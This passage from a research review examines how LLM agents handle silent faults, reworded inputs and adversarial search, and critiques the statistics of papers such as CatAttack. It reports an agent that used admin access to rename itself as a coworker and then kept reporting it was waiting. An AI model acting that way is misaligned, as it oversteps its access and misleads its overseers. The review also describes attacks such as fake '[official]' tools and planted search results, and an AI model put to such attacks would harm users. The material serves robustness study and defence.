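Recovery was 37.15 points lower when faults were silent, averaged over temporary and permanent faults. The first column is more informative because a temporary fault disappears when the agent repeats the call, so both cells require the same simple action. The 54-point difference between them must come mostly from agents that didn't realize they should repeat the call.

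These results also suggest why Wang and colleagues found open failures so harmful. An error message helps when the agent can try again or use another method. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the information is unavailable, while a partly wrong result may still contain something useful.

The warning made a large difference to some models. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of tasks when nothing was wrong but only 7% with temporary silent faults. With the warning, its completion rate under those faults rose to 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 6% to 28%. Agents therefore miss some errors they are able to find because they don't look for them unless told to.

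Some silent errors are unfair to count against an agent. A wrong but believable price would fool a careful person too, unless another source contradicted it. But a negative stock level or a refund status of "tuna" should make anyone suspicious.

### Do agents notice anything wrong?

To check whether agents notice faults but handle them badly, Xu and colleagues read the reasoning and actions in 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on tasks the model had solved without the perturbation. In 27 runs, the agent never expressed doubt about any value or conclusion. In two, it expressed a passing doubt. In the remaining run, it stated a problem clearly, decided that it couldn't finish and stopped, without asking the user or checking the source again. The agent never suggested in any run that its instructions, context or tools might have been altered.

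The most common first mistake, in 13 of the runs, was to accept a false value and use it in later work. In the other runs, the agent reversed a judgment, invented an identifier, wrote faulty code, left out a requirement or gave up.

This audit covers only one model's failures, so it can't show how often agents in general notice faults. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent spotted the problem and recovered, because those runs succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also lost a larger share of its score on APEX-Agents than any other model. The 30 runs cover only 13 different tasks, and a model can suspect a problem without writing it down.

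It is also reasonable for the agent to follow its instructions, because that is why people give it procedures, and an agent that questioned every line of a policy would be slow and annoying. It should check a value only when the value looks strange, when two sources disagree, or when an irreversible action such as a refund depends on it.

### Stronger models and thinking mode

The average score of the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative drop of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative drop of 26.4%. Averaging each model's percentage loss on Toolathlon instead gives about 30%, because the weaker models lost larger shares of their scores.

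The table ranks the models by a published index of general capability. Each cell gives the clean score, the perturbed score and the share lost.

| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 (15.8%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (11.6%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 (5.7%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (12.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 (2.5%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28.1%) |
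| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 (43.1%) | 12.0 → 7.1 (40.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 (4.4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (24.7%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27.4%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (55.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 (46.6%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (23.6%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 (14.1%) | 24.0 → 16.4 (31.7%) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 (15.5%) | 16.0 → 8.3 (48.1%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 (40.5%) | 24.0 → 18.7 (22.1%) |

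On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. But across all ten models, the link between capability and robustness is weak, and with so few models it could be due to chance. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, yet one lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and the other lost 46.6%.

The individual figures are uncertain. Each model attempted each task only once without a perturbation, so we can't tell how much scores vary between identical runs, and each clean score comes from only 25 runs. Hunyuan-3-High's clean score of 16% on Toolathlon amounts to four successes. With three successes its loss would have been 31%, and with five it would have been 58%. The researchers used the 25 out of 79 Toolathlon tasks for which they could finish all the runs within their budget, so the tasks are not a random sample.

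A more serious problem is that many of the edits change the meaning, so a loss of 21.8% does not mean that a harmless change of wording would lower an agent's score by a fifth. Xu and colleagues found that two edits to the same input tended to damage the same tasks slightly more often than two edits of the same type did (correlations of 0.45 and 0.37), but the gap is too small to support a strong conclusion.

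Zhu and colleagues compared models by size instead of general capability. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in success on clean tasks but only 4.88 points in recovery from faults. The ratio of these gains, 3.66, is imprecise because it comes from straight lines fitted to six points, and the models come from four companies with different training methods. The result is moderate evidence that larger models don't automatically get much better at recovery.

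Some models have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason at length before acting. Wang and colleagues conclude that thinking models are less robust than others in most settings. They suggest that these models treat a fault as a meaningful clue and build an elaborate argument around it. This may happen in individual runs, but their main table gives little support for the general claim.

The fairest comparison is between the same model with thinking mode on and off. On τ²-bench with faulty tool results, thinking mode reduced the share of the score lost in six of eight such pairs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 32% without thinking and 22% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 45% without it and 47% with it. On the search questions, the thinking models as a group lost more, about 22% against 18%, but the two groups contain partly different models. Thinking mode clearly doesn't make agents immune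 to bad information, but it probably doesn't make them more vulnerable either.

### A case where false observations helped

An experiment in *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) seems to contradict everything above. It gave language models a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Some parts block others, and the agent has to work out the hidden order by trying to move them. In the physical version, OpenAI's o1 chose the moves and a robot arm carried them out. The model received colour photographs, photographs with depth information, or an exact written list of each part's position.

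The model solved 8 of 10 trials with each kind of input, but it took up to 15 steps with the exact list and up to 11 with plain photographs, even though it often misread the photographs. Ten trials are too few to prove much, so the researchers built a simulation to test whether the mistakes were helping.

In the simulation, GPT-4o chose a part to move and then read a report of what had happened, which was reversed with a set probability. The model solved 23.3% of trials when every report was true. Its success rate peaked at roughly two thirds, about 2.85 times as high, when 40% of the reports were false, and fell again with more noise. There were 30 trials at each noise level, so the exact peak is uncertain, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gain this large.

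Zenkri and Brock found that GPT-4o often repeated a series of moves that had already failed. It did this less often when it received false reports, and trials with less repetition succeeded more often. The false reports most likely helped by pushing the model to try something new, which is enough to solve a small puzzle where a wrong move wastes only one step. Better reasoning is an unlikely explanation, since four in ten of the reports were wrong.

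Both models are old, and a wrong refund is much harder to undo than a wrong move on a lockbox. Still, the result shows that a perturbation can raise a score by interrupting a bad habit, without making the agent better at the task. A scaffold that blocked repeated moves might help as much without giving the agent false information.

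## Searching for the most damaging change

Most of the tests described so far use changes that researchers wrote in advance or drew at random. These tests can miss the worst case, which matters when the person choosing the input wants the agent to fail. A dishonest customer of the online shop can try different wordings until one wins an improper refund, then post it on a forum for others to use. To estimate that risk, testers have to run a similar search themselves.

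### The search as an optimization problem

Let *L*(*x*′) be the agent's average loss on input *x*′. If a failed run counts as 1 and a success as 0, this is just the chance of failure. Adversarial search looks for the permitted change that makes it as large as possible:

*x*\* = arg max *L*(*x*′), with *x*′ in *D*(*x*).

An attacker may prefer one sentence *t* that works on many tasks, like the trigger phrases of Wallace and colleagues. The quantity to maximize is then the average over tasks,

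(1/*N*) Σᵢ *L*(*x*ᵢ + *t*),

where *x*ᵢ + *t* is task *i* with the sentence added. A shared sentence can't do more damage on average than the worst sentence for each task separately, but the attacker needs to find it only once and can use it on tasks nobody has seen yet.

The loss could measure something other than wrong answers, such as the number of tokens if the aim is to raise the operator's bill. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) searched for changes that spoil the reasoning but leave the answer correct. In one successful case, the model wrote that 20/3 = 5 before reaching the correct answer.

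Text can't change in tiny steps as pixel values can, so *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the search for malicious instructions as optimization over a discrete space of texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible strings of just five tokens. Someone who has the model's weights can estimate which token swaps will raise the loss, but the weights of most commercial models are secret. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, add that such searches often produce strange strings that a filter or a human reviewer would reject.

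Runs are also expensive, and their results vary by chance. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time whatever the wording. A tester who tries 50 wordings once each will see about five failures and may wrongly report those wordings as damaging. Retesting them on fresh runs helps catch such errors but costs more. The search also tends to produce inputs outside *D*(*x*), since the easiest way to get a "wrong" answer is to change the meaning of the question.

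A common shortcut is to search on a proxy model that takes less compute to run, then try the changes it turns up on the real target. This works only if the changes transfer, meaning that those that cause errors in one model also cause errors in the other, as the 2019 trigger phrases did.

### CatAttack

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used the shortcut to find sentences that make reasoning models fail at maths. Their method, CatAttack, needs three models. The attacker, GPT-4o, adds text before or after a maths problem and checks the draft for changes in meaning. The proxy, DeepSeek V3, answers the altered problem, and the judge compares that answer with the correct one. If the proxy is right, the attacker reads its response and tries again, up to 20 times. The real target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company. Searching directly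 on R1 would have been slow and costly because it produces long chains of thought.

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Sampled from several collections | 2,000 |
| V3 solves the original | 1,618 |
| CatAttack makes V3 fail | 574 (35% of those) |
| The same altered problem makes R1 fail | about 114 (20% of those) |

The researchers then checked R1's failures by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the original, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 real failures out of the 114, so the true transfer rate was probably nearer 10% than 20%. Some of V3's 574 failures must also have involved problems whose meaning had changed.

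From the surviving attacks, the researchers chose three sentences that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of your earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added these to 225 problems and ran each version several times. The table gives the error rate as a multiple of the rate on the original problems. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's outputs.

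| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | "Around 175?" | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

The cat fact, which gave the method its name, had no effect on R1 in this test, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

### Three times a small number

The abstract also reports that the likelihood of an error increases by over 300%. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is 300% of the old rate but an increase of 200%, or 3 percentage points. Its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 95.5%, a relative drop of 3%. On 225 problems, that means about ten wrong answers instead of three or four. One student would hardly notice, but a service that answers a million questions would give 30,000 more wrong answers.

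Ratios of error rates make strong models look fragile. A weaker model whose error rate rose from 20% to 30% would be 1.5 times as likely to fail as before, but its accuracy would have fallen by more than three times as many percentage points as R1's.

Part of the tripling also comes from the scoring method. The combined score counts an error if any of the three sentences caused one, so R1 had three chances to fail on each problem, while the baseline appears to be the average for a single run. If R1 attempted the unaltered problem three times, with a 1.5% chance of error each time, it would make at least one error up to 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the time. The results for individual sentences are a fairer guide, and they show that the largest effect on R1 is a doubling, from about three wrong answers in 225 to about seven.

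At least one error was understandable. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and earns back the cost in ten months, so her monthly revenue must be $4,000. With the savings advice added, V3 answered $4,625, which is correct if Kim sets aside a fifth of her profit each month. The advice was supposed to be irrelevant, but in a problem about money it reads like a condition.

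The added sentences also made answers longer. This table shows how often the answer to an altered problem exceeded a given multiple of the original length.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

On one geometry problem, R1 used 2,346 tokens and correctly answered 61. With the question about 175 added at the end, it used 16,420 tokens. It made an algebra mistake, reached a contradiction and answered 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. But answer lengths also vary between runs on the same text, and Rajeev and colleagues don't compare two clean runs, so an unknown part of these percentages is noise.

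### Newer models

There appears to be no published test of the three CatAttack sentences on the strongest models of 2026. The sentences would probably have little effect, since o4-mini handled irrelevant sentences well in Golsefid's tests. *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that fixed distractions have limited effect on current models.

Letting the target's behaviour guide the search produced harder cases. For a multiple-choice question, a proxy model writes one distraction for each wrong answer. The program then scores each altered question higher the more often the target fails, but subtracts a penalty for stacking additions. It adds further distractions to the highest-scoring versions. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a related search to direct new test questions to areas where a model keeps failing, while still trying areas the search has hardly explored.

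Access to a model's weights makes the search much more powerful. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), three-token prefixes cut a DeepSeek model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 61%. The accuracy of CODI, which does its intermediate reasoning in internal numbers instead of text, fell from 56% to 8%. Both models are far weaker than the frontier models of 2026.

Frontier models are still vulnerable when the attacker controls a source they trust. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) put one piece of misinformation at the top of an agent's search results. Accuracy collapsed for every frontier model tested, even though the agents had unlimited access to truthful pages. They made about as many tool calls as before and stayed confident in their answers. The attacker didn't need an elaborate search for the most damaging change, because placing the misinformation first was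 enough. However, this is a fault perturbation, so we can learn little from it about the effect of harmless sentences.

### Stress-testing planners

Engineers searched for failures in control systems long before language models began to plan. In adaptive stress testing, a program disturbs a simulated system step by step and earns a reward for bringing it closer to failure. Researchers applied this method to aircraft collision-avoidance systems in 2015 and later to self-driving cars. In 2020 they used it on neural networks that steer from images. This was an early case of adversarial search against a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions from observations). Attacks on Go programs, covered in a later section, are another early case.

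*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models that drive a simulated car, land a spacecraft on the moon or guide a robot through a crowd. In the driving task, the model reads a description of the traffic and chooses to merge left, merge right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

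The tester can vary the phrasing by asking for cautious or aggressive driving, shuffling the details, and including or omitting worked examples. The tester can also imitate faulty sensors by adding noise and hiding up to three of the four kinds of reading (position, speed, acceleration and lane). There are 15 possible combinations of visible readings. The other four choices (driving style, order of details, worked examples and noise) have two options each, so there are 15 × 2⁴ = 240 possible settings.

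The search freezes one moment of traffic and goes through these steps:

1. Starting from the unaltered prompt, it adds one change, favouring changes that have worked well and ones it has seldom tried.
2. It asks the model for a decision five times.
3. It calculates how undesirable the five decisions are.
4. It rewards the change by the amount that undesirability rose, then adds another change or starts again.

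One measure of undesirability is entropy,

*H* = −β Σₐ (*C*ₐ/*N*) log(*C*ₐ/*N*),

where *N* is the number of decisions, *C*ₐ is how many of them were action *a*, and β scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. *H* is zero if the model makes the same choice all five times. Another measure uses the simulator's own score, so that it finds decisions leading to a crash.

Varied decisions are sometimes reasonable. Merging left and merging right may be equally safe, and a model told to drive aggressively should act differently from one told to be careful. But in one dangerous situation, Llama 3.2 3B was equally likely to speed up and to slow down. In the crowd, many changes led Qwen to steer the robot away from its goal or towards other people, or to exceed the speed limit. Chakraborty and colleagues also used the results to write prompts for new driving situations. Some of these prompts made Qwen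 crash, but causing crashes consistently was hard.

The evidence that the search beats random sampling is less clear. With entropy as the target, a search of the whole space found that 46% of settings produced more than two different actions. Two partial searches, which each visited about 60 settings, found 45% and 47%. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as a sign that partial searches are efficient, and they certainly require less computation. But a random sample of 60 settings should also contain about 46% such settings, so on this measure the guided search showed no advantage over random sampling.

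The later version of the paper sets up a fairer comparison for Qwen, in which guided and random search each test the same number of settings, about 120 of the 240. Random search would find about half of the bad settings, so even a perfect search could find at most about twice as many. Guided search should help much more in spaces too large to cover, such as free text.

Chakraborty and colleagues also doubt that proxies are reliable. They call it infeasible to use one model to characterize another, because the models they tested drove so differently. CatAttack's results don't contradict this, since a proxy can still help find changes worth trying on the target. About a tenth of the changes CatAttack found this way worked. But tests on a proxy can't show how often the target fails or uncover weaknesses that only the target has.

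### Tools with misleading labels

Many agents choose tools from open registries, where anyone can publish a tool. With hundreds of tools available, a search program (the retriever) first picks a short list, and the model chooses from it by reading names and descriptions. Yeon and colleagues tested what happens when a publisher designs tools to get the model to choose them.

The search started with 300 genuine tools and a short list of ten. In each of ten rounds, a small language model saw which tool the agent had just picked and wrote five new tools to replace the previous five. The program then copied the input fields of genuine tools, swapped letters for look-alikes and added labels such as "v2" or "[official]". None of the new tools did anything. In one trial, the agent chose "TimeBridge Pro [official]" over a working booking tool in nine of the ten rounds.

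A trial counted as a success only if the agent chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds. From *s* successes in *n* trials, the researchers calculated an upper bound *p* on the true success rate by solving

Σⱼ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over *j* = 0, …, *s*.

If the true success rate were higher than *p*, so few successes would occur less than 5% of the time. About 180 successes in 1,000 trials give an upper bound of about 20%, the bound found for the two most harmful kinds of added tool: useless tools with impressive labels, and near-copies that crowd out the genuine ones. Without the added tools, the four models chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time.

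That contrast is overstated because it compares one choice with ten in a row. After a single round with the impressive labels, five fake entries lowered the bound for Llama 3.1 8B from 81% to 50%. The near-copies are also a partly unfair test of the model, because by the tenth round they had pushed every suitable tool off the short list in 89% of trials. But when the researchers forced a suitable tool onto the list, the bound for the impressive labels rose only to 43%, because the model was choosing fakes even with a suitable tool listed beside them.

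This fits the earlier evidence that agents rely on tool descriptions. Five defences, including filters for suspicious text and removal of near-copies, left both bounds below 50%. All four models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may do much better.

Raj and colleagues cite a more dramatic result, that "certified accuracy" falls close to 0% when someone tampers with the tools. They are probably referring to the first version of the same study, which gave lower bounds on accuracy, according to *CAGE* (2026). The true accuracy could be much higher than a lower bound near zero. The revised version's upper bound of 20% is stronger evidence because it rules out a high success rate against these tools.

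### When a search finds nothing

A failed search shows only that one method found no damaging change within one budget. The tool experiment shows how much the method matters. When the program ignored the agent's previous choices and kept the best of several candidates, the upper bound on the agent's reliability for the impressive labels was 43%. When the program used feedback from the agent, with the same number of queries, the bound was 20%. Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger generator, such as one with access to the model's weights, could lower it further.

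Fixed test sets have the same weakness. In its tests without access to the model's weights, *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* counts a success only if the model succeeds on every text in a fixed pool. Adding texts to the pool could lower that score but not raise it, so the score can overestimate how well the model would do against the worst possible text.

Random tests can support a claim about the average failure rate. If 300 randomly drawn wordings produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Only a search of every permitted change can rule out a rare damaging wording, and that is practical for 240 driving prompts but not for everything a customer might type. When a search finds no damaging change, the report should therefore state which changes the search allowed, how it looked for them, how many runs it used and whether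 it had access to the model's weights. The result also goes out of date, because attackers will have better models to search with next year.

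## How one change spreads through a run

After an input change causes an agent to make a mistake, the agent may still have many steps left to notice the mistake or build on it. The final damage depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how often it recovers from them.

### A model of derailing and recovering

Suppose an agent is either on track or off track after each step. An agent on track derails at the next step with probability *e*, and an agent off track recovers with probability *r*. The run succeeds if the agent is on track after the last step.

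If an agent never recovers from errors, it has to get every step right. With an error rate of *e* per step, its chance of doing so over 20 steps is (1 − *e*)²⁰, which is 67% when *e* is 2% and 44% when *e* is 4%. A perturbation that raises the error rate per step from 2% to 4% therefore lowers the success rate by 23 percentage points.

To include recovery, let *p*ₜ be the chance that the agent is on track after step *t*, starting from *p*₀ = 1. It can be on track after the next step either because it stayed there or because it came back:

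*p*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)*p*ₜ + *r*(1 − *p*ₜ) = *r* + (1 − *e* − *r*)*p*ₜ.

This chance stops changing when it reaches *r*/(*e* + *r*). At each step, the distance from that level shrinks by the factor 1 − *e* − *r*. After *n* steps,

*p*ₙ = *r*/(*e* + *r*) + [*e*/(*e* + *r*)] × (1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ.

With *r* = 0 this is (1 − *e*)ⁿ again. Some values:

| Derails (*e*) | Recovers (*r*) | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
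|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 67% | 13% |
| 4% | 0% | 44% | 2% |
| 4% | 5% | 62% | 56% |
| 4% | 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 2% | 20% | 91% | 91% |

With a recovery rate of 20%, the same doubling of *e* causes a drop of about 8 points instead of 23, and a long run is hardly riskier than a short one.

The formula also gives the effect of a single error. If two copies of a run have *m* steps left, and one is on track while a perturbation has just pushed the other off, their chances of being on track differ by 1. Each further step multiplies that difference by 1 − *e* − *r*, so the error lowers the final success rate by (1 − *e* − *r*)ᵐ. With *e* = 4% and *r* = 20%, that is 76 percentage points with one step left, 25 with five and 6 with ten. In this model, late errors do the most harm because the agent has the fewest steps left to correct them.

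A recovery rate of 20% per step is high for a weak agent. In *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, carried out customer-service and other tool-use tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra marked its errors. About 19.5% of the steps contained an error, and the agent later corrected 18.7% of those. The first figure differs from *e* because one wrong step can cause the next, and the second differs from *r* because it is the chance that the agent ever corrects an error. If the agent has ten steps to correct an error, 18.7% corresponds to an *r* of about 2% per step. With *e* at 4%, the chance of success over 20 steps would then be 53%.

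### What the model leaves out

An agent that gets back on track may still make more mistakes than one that never went off it, although the model assumes that the two perform equally well. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the plan and all the knowledge a long task required, so that they only had to carry it out. The language models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier ones. Making them larger did not remove the effect, but letting them think before answering reduced it. This may partly explain why language models in an earlier experiment did worse on the last of several unrelated problems.

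The model also treats all steps off the right path alike. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same AI model on the same task. A tool call outside the usual solution raised the chance that the next call would also be outside it by 22.7 percentage points, more than doubling the normal rate. The chance was still below one half, so the agent often returns to the usual solution on the next call, but some of these calls start a longer decline.

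Some errors also can't be undone. Once the agent in the online shop has sent the refund to PayPal, noticing the mistake no longer helps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) adds a third state for irreversible failure. In its example, a clean run picks up an error with probability 3% per step, and a run with an error fails for good with probability 5% per step. The chance of ending a 100-step run without an error is about 5% if the agent never recovers and about 60% if its recovery rate is 25%. The speed of recovery matters because the agent has to recover before it acts on the error.

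Finally, an agent may hold false information for some time before using it. Until then, testing its actions would not reveal the error.

Experiments with injected faults suggest that many runs can succeed despite a single error. *VERSE* (2026) inserted one fault at a time into 297 successful runs and replayed them. Of the 3,868 faults, 1,382 (36%) turned the success into a failure. Two faults together did so 81% of the time. The 81% covers only three pairings of fault types, so it isn't directly comparable to the 36%, but in each pairing two faults did more harm than either one alone.

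### Drift after a change of wording

Zhang and Guo studied what happens between a harmless edit and the final answer. They tested ten models on school maths, competition maths and questions that require facts from several documents. Each model worked both with a plain chain of thought and in a loop of thoughts and actions. Some extra configurations brought the total to 68 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold.

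Zhang and Guo compared wording edits (paraphrases and synonyms) with layout edits, which changed the order or formatting or added an irrelevant sentence. After matching the two groups for how much of the text they altered, they found that wording edits changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often. The difference went the same way in 64 of the 68 combinations. Random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, because it should affect both groups about equally.

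However, the gap varied widely between model families. Without the Qwen models, it averaged 11.1 points over 48 combinations, so it must have averaged about 40 in the 20 Qwen combinations. Qwen models also wrote and checked the paraphrases. When a different model rejudged a sample of the decisions, it agreed only moderately with the first judge, and the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 combinations. Most of the ten models are small or old, and several have 1 to 9 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026.

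To follow the spread step by step, Zhang and Guo recorded 1,800 new runs by an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B. After a wording edit, the first action usually stayed the same, but from the second step on, the model's thoughts were less similar to those of the clean run than they were after a layout edit. The difference was 5.6 points at step 2 and about 9 points at steps 3 and 4. The model explicitly corrected itself in only about 2% of cases after either kind of edit.

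This drift was mostly harmless. In the same model, wording edits changed the final answer only about 1 point more often than layout edits. Some of the drift may also be superficial, because a model that reads "fills 4 trays" instead of "makes 4 trays" will probably use the new verb in its own thoughts. The measurements are good evidence that a paraphrase can alter the text of a run after an identical start, but only weak evidence that the altered text leads to a wrong answer.

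### False information in scientific tasks

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, tested much stronger models on more serious changes. They turned 620 problems from biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into conversations of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depend on earlier results. Their benchmark, SCIARP, adds one of 13 kinds of perturbation to what the agent reads at some turn, and the agent then continues live from there. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran each model three times on every version.

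| Stage | What the perturbation does | Loss in success (points) | Loss in progress (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Changes terms, units or symbols, or omits a condition | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Evidence | Adds a false premise or citation, alters data, or makes sources conflict | 21.7 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning | Contradicts an earlier result, treats a correlation as a cause, or suggests a wrong method | 50.7 | 22.8 |
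| Conclusion | Presses for certainty or for agreement with an authority | 31.5 | 17.5 |

"Progress" is the share of turns in which the agent finished the current subtask and produced what the next one needed. Faulty evidence lowered the success rate by more than 20 points but hardly affected progress, because agents kept completing subtasks with the bad information.

The largest loss came from telling an agent, mid-task, that a correlation proves a cause. That is substantial misinformation, so the loss should not count as an effect of a small change. Changes of terms, units and symbols come closer to preserving meaning, but the same group includes omitted conditions, which can leave the agent without information it needs.

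The scoring was also strict. A run counted as a success only if both the human assessors and a language model judged the answer right and the whole process valid. A run that accepted the false claim but still reached the right answer could therefore fail. The language model was Claude Opus 5, which also had the smallest losses of the eight models in three of the four groups. It was not shown which model had produced each run, and the human check reduces the risk that it favoured its own, but a different judge would have been better.

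Some perturbations did no visible harm for several turns. Among failures caused by a false citation, 74% appeared only after at least two further turns, as did 58% of those caused by altered data. New terminology had its effect at once in 94% of cases, probably because an agent has to interpret a term immediately but may not need a number until much later.

Effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared lasted to the end of the task in 82.9% of cases and disappeared in the other 17.1%. These figures leave out effects that stayed within a single turn, so 17.1% is not an overall recovery rate. Effects that appeared near the end also had little time to disappear.

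Stronger models were not always more robust. On the clean tasks used to test false premises, GPT-5.6 succeeded 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 5 succeeded 89.1% of the time. Adding the false premise lowered GPT-5.6's success rate by 31.1 percentage points and Claude Opus 5's by 16.9, which put Claude Opus 5 ahead.

### How failed runs unfold

Errors that nobody planted can spread in the same way. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different coworker. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. It never searched the staff directory or checked who had received the message.

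The researchers also had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its first cause. They could measure the position of that cause in most of the runs, and in half of those it lay within the first 18% of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but the agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of them. Similarly, in the audit by Xu and colleagues, 27 of 30 failed runs contained no expression of doubt.

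In 34 runs, the agents noticed a problem and responded by retrying, changing their plan or doing something else, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent chose a new action but kept the false belief that had led to the old one, so the same problem came back in another form.

These figures can't show how often agents recover, because every run in the sample failed. The instructions were also to mark the earliest error that contributed to the failure, which makes the typical starting point earlier. No human checked the full set of annotations, but in 52 of 88 runs the starting point was within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked independently.

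### Editing a model's own reasoning

Researchers can study recovery more precisely by changing a sentence in a model's chain of thought and letting the model continue. An early example is *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Averaged over where the mistake was inserted, such edits changed about half of the answers on algebra problems but only about 7% on easy science questions. The model is now obsolete, but later work also found that the effect depends on the task.

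*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) is the most thorough test of newer models. The researchers tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths, science and logic problems that every model had solved. They interrupted each chain of thought at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven edits. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain. The model then continued eight times from each edited chain, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five of the eight answers were right.

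Recovery was close to perfect in most cases, and larger models generally did better. In one problem, the model had to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is written in front of it. The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the problem and set up the correct equation. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

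Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to expressed doubt. In unedited chains, about 15% of sentences questioned the preceding reasoning. That share jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. But when another model paraphrased the whole chain so far, it removed most of the hesitant phrases. The original model then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of its sentences. Although the paraphrase kept the meaning, it reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the other six edits.

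That suggests doubt helps models recover, but most of the models also wrote much shorter chains after the paraphrase, some about 60% shorter, so the loss could come from less reasoning instead. Adding the word "Wait" straight after an edit is a more direct test. Done 10% of the way into logic problems, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points for unrelated openings but by only about 1 point for wrong steps and false facts. Models were already recovering from most of those, so there was little room for improvement. Doubt probably helps a model that has wandered off the subject, but the evidence that it is the main way models correct false statements is weaker.

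Models also used extra computation to recover. An invented fact lengthened the remaining reasoning by 10% to 22% for most models, while the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by more than half for every model and made it several times longer for two of them.

In another test, a different model took over after the edit. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, recovered in 97% of cases when it continued chains started by the smallest model. The smallest model recovered in only 67% of cases when it continued QwQ-32B's chains, hardly better than its 65% on its own chains. Recovery therefore depended far more on which model continued the chain than on which model started it.

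### When the written reasoning matters

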